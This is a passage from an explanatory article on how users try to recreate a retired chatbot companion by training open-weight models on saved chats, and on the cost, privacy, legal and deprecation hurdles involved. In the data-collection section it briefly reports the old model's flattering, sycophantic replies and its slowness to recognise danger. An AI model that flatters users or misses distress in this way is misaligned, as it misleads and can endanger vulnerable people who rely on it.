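The researchers concluded that training captured how people communicate but not what they know. The three-point gain in personality is also rather small for the extra work. The study imitated people rather than chatbots, and a larger model might do better, but the prompts from the previous section are worth trying before spending weeks on training.

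The most visible habits are often the easiest to transfer. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) treats shared vocabulary and reply templates as signs that one model was trained on another, and examines features such as how replies open and close and whether they use lists. A copy of GPT-4o could match all of these and still misjudge when to tease the user.

An adapter may also need a prompt. According to its developers at opus-research, *bernard-gpt-oss-20b-lora*, a character adapter for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, won't stay in character on neutral requests without a system message. They advise keeping the message short, because long instructions make the model plan how to comply and its voice becomes stilted.

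Maiya and colleagues published the adapters and training data from their character experiments, so anyone can download their loving persona, which is warm but is not a copy of GPT-4o.

### Attempts to rebuild GPT-4o

In February 2026, some users were campaigning for the original weights. Others were using GPT-4o to train their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, but the article gives no details of the training. A separate model trained on GPT-4o's replies keeps working after OpenAI shuts GPT-4o down, while a set-up that only sends messages to GPT-4o through the API does not.

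Several projects have since tried to make this easier. *Keep4o* is a set of tools that turns a ChatGPT export into training data. It aims to reproduce the structure and tone of GPT-4o's replies, what the model refuses, and when it asks for clarification or uses tools. The developers warn that exports are highly private and tell users not to upload them with their code. In an optional step, another language model cleans up the data. If that model runs on a company's servers, the user is sending that company perhaps years of intimate conversations.

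Project-4o's *Open4o-GPT* had the broader aim of giving everyone a small model that felt like GPT-4o. The project planned to train adapters for models with 3 to 7 billion weights, focusing on "personality, not parameters". By June 2026 it had not released a model.

In *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, a forum thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named Giorgi asked whether archived chats and a 7-billion-weight model were enough to bring back an assistant's personality, memory and conversational flow. One person replied that a full reconstruction would take more than a trillion weights and enormous computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's size, so the number is a guess, but the reply is right that a small model can't do everything GPT-4o did. Giorgi's goal was more modest, and a model of about 30 billion weights seems a better starting point for it than one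 with 7 billion.

Luca's creator was delighted and wrote, "He came back 100%." This is good evidence that a rebuilt companion can satisfy the person who built it, but weak evidence that Luca behaves as he did before, because someone who has worked for weeks to recover a companion badly wants to recognise him.

Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison in which people who knew GPT-4o judged a rebuilt version. The closest is a LessWrong post, *persona self replication experiment*, which tested whether a trained Llama model could reproduce one user-created GPT-4o persona. The persona was barely detectable without a prompt, but when the Llama model was given one, a judge could not tell it apart from the GPT-4o persona. That judge was a language model rather than a person.

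Users could adapt the blind test described earlier. They would leave 30 conversations out of the training data, give the copy the user's messages from those conversations, and ask another person who knew GPT-4o to pick the original replies. It would also help to include a third set of replies from the same open model with good instructions and no adapter. If the judge finds those just as convincing, a prompt would have worked as well as the training.

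### Moving a companion without training

Many people who talk about saving a companion are moving text from one system to another, which is easier than training a model. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090*, describes importing years of ChatGPT conversations to a home PC that runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, where the old chats can be searched. This gives a user a private archive and perhaps a better-informed assistant, but the model's weights don't change, so it still behaves mostly as it did before.

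Many Chinese users faced this problem in July 2026. Rules that took effect on 15 July banned human-like AI services from encouraging emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors. That day, at least two major platforms withdrew the companions that users had created, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). People took screenshots of years of conversation or exported more than a million characters of text to programs on their own computers. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free export tool three days before the deadline, and dozens of people commented that their companions were back.

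A woman who goes by Yezi paid to export 35,000 messages with a companion modelled on her former boyfriend. She condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and moved him to a role-play app rather than to a model of her own. The new version had no sense of time, so it couldn't stay up late with her or tell her to go to bed. It no longer seemed to have a life of its own, and talked only about what she brought up. Yezi was still happy to have him back.

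If the 35,000 messages averaged 30 characters, her 5,000-character summary was about half a per cent as long as the full text, so it must have left out nearly everything. The missing sense of time probably has another cause, since a language model has no clock and the old app may have supplied the time with each message. Training on all the messages might have restored more of his manner, but not his sense of time.

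Other users had less success or didn't try. A student called Xiaojing couldn't transfer her chats because another user had created the character she talked to. She rebuilt his personality by hand in another app, but his replies were incoherent and she gave up. A young man moved nothing because he believed neither the memories nor the voice could be copied. Voice mattered a lot to some people, and text training can't reproduce it. One woman had spent three days adjusting how her companion spoke, down to the rise and fall at the end of particular words.

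### Getting the right replies

People who want to copy GPT-4o have two sources of data, and both have gaps. One is replies saved from ChatGPT, which come from the versions people miss. But an export may also contain replies from GPT-5 and from conversations that ChatGPT switched to another model, and the user needs to remove as many of these replies as possible.

Users can ask GPT-4o new questions through the API, but only until 14 January 2027, and only in versions older than the one ChatGPT users lost. One user wrote in *GPT4o*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the 2024 snapshots were "clearly not the same". 凤凰网 reported that the oldest, from May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Collecting 10,000 replies of 400 tokens from the two that remain, using prompts of 200 tokens, costs only about $45 at GPT-4o's standard prices.

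New questions are useful because one person's chats cover few situations. A model trained on late-night conversations about work may sound like GPT-4o when the user complains about a manager, but use its own style when asked for a ghost story. Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. After training on 6,000 examples of one type of factual question, a copy came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. A user who wants to recreate only the late-night conversations may therefore need far less data than one who wants to reproduce all of GPT-4o's behavior.

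Saved chats also omit some of the information GPT-4o was given. For example, GPT-4o might have asked about a user's sister because ChatGPT's memory included a note that she was ill. The export may contain the reply but not the note, so a model trained on it learns to mention personal details that appear nowhere in the conversation. It may later make up such details. Removing these replies from the training data, or adding the missing facts to the prompts, should help.

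Flattery is harder to separate from warmth. The copy learns from every reply in the training set, and those from the days of the April 2025 update are especially flattering. Users can reduce the flattery by deleting those replies and keeping plenty in which GPT-4o disagreed with them, but many people will be reluctant to delete the kindest replies.

The copy may also learn to be slow to recognise danger, as Keeman and Keeman found GPT-4o to be, and a version that users train themselves has no separate filter or router to catch what it misses. This matters most for people who rely on a companion when they are most distressed.

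OpenAI's terms are also a legal obstacle, because they have long forbidden customers to use its output to develop models that compete with its own. A companion that one person runs at home hardly competes with ChatGPT, but publishing the model or charging for it carries a larger risk. The terms may have changed, and the licence of the open model being trained may add its own restrictions, so it is worth checking both.

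### Why fine-tuning at OpenAI doesn't last

Fine-tuning GPT-4o itself would give a closer match than training Gemma, because the user would start from nearly the right weights. OpenAI has sold this as a service, but customers never receive the weights, so a fine-tuned model runs only on OpenAI's machines and shuts down on the same date as the model it was built from.

OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service to new work in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from all remaining customers on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o's last two snapshots will shut down eight days later, so a model trained on one just before the deadline will be usable for little more than a week. Customers who trained the August snapshot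 on Microsoft's cloud have longer, but they can't export the trained model either.

### Keeping an open-weight model

A downloaded open-weight model stays the same unless the user changes it, even if the company stops offering the download. According to Ballantyne, Mayes and Quan (2025) in *Own your AI*, Google lets anyone adapt its Gemma models and run them on their own hardware, and people had published 85,000 variants by October 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first with open weights since GPT-2.

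The owner takes over the provider's job of keeping the model usable. That means backing up the adapter, the original weights it depends on, the system prompt, the settings and a working copy of the software. Graphics cards fail, and in ten years the software may need changes to run on a new card.

The chats themselves are probably the most valuable thing to keep. An adapter made for Gemma 4 won't work with a better open model released in 2028, but users can train a new adapter on the same chats. The quality of the starting model made a large difference in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, so someone disappointed with a rebuilt GPT-4o today may get a better one later from the same chats.
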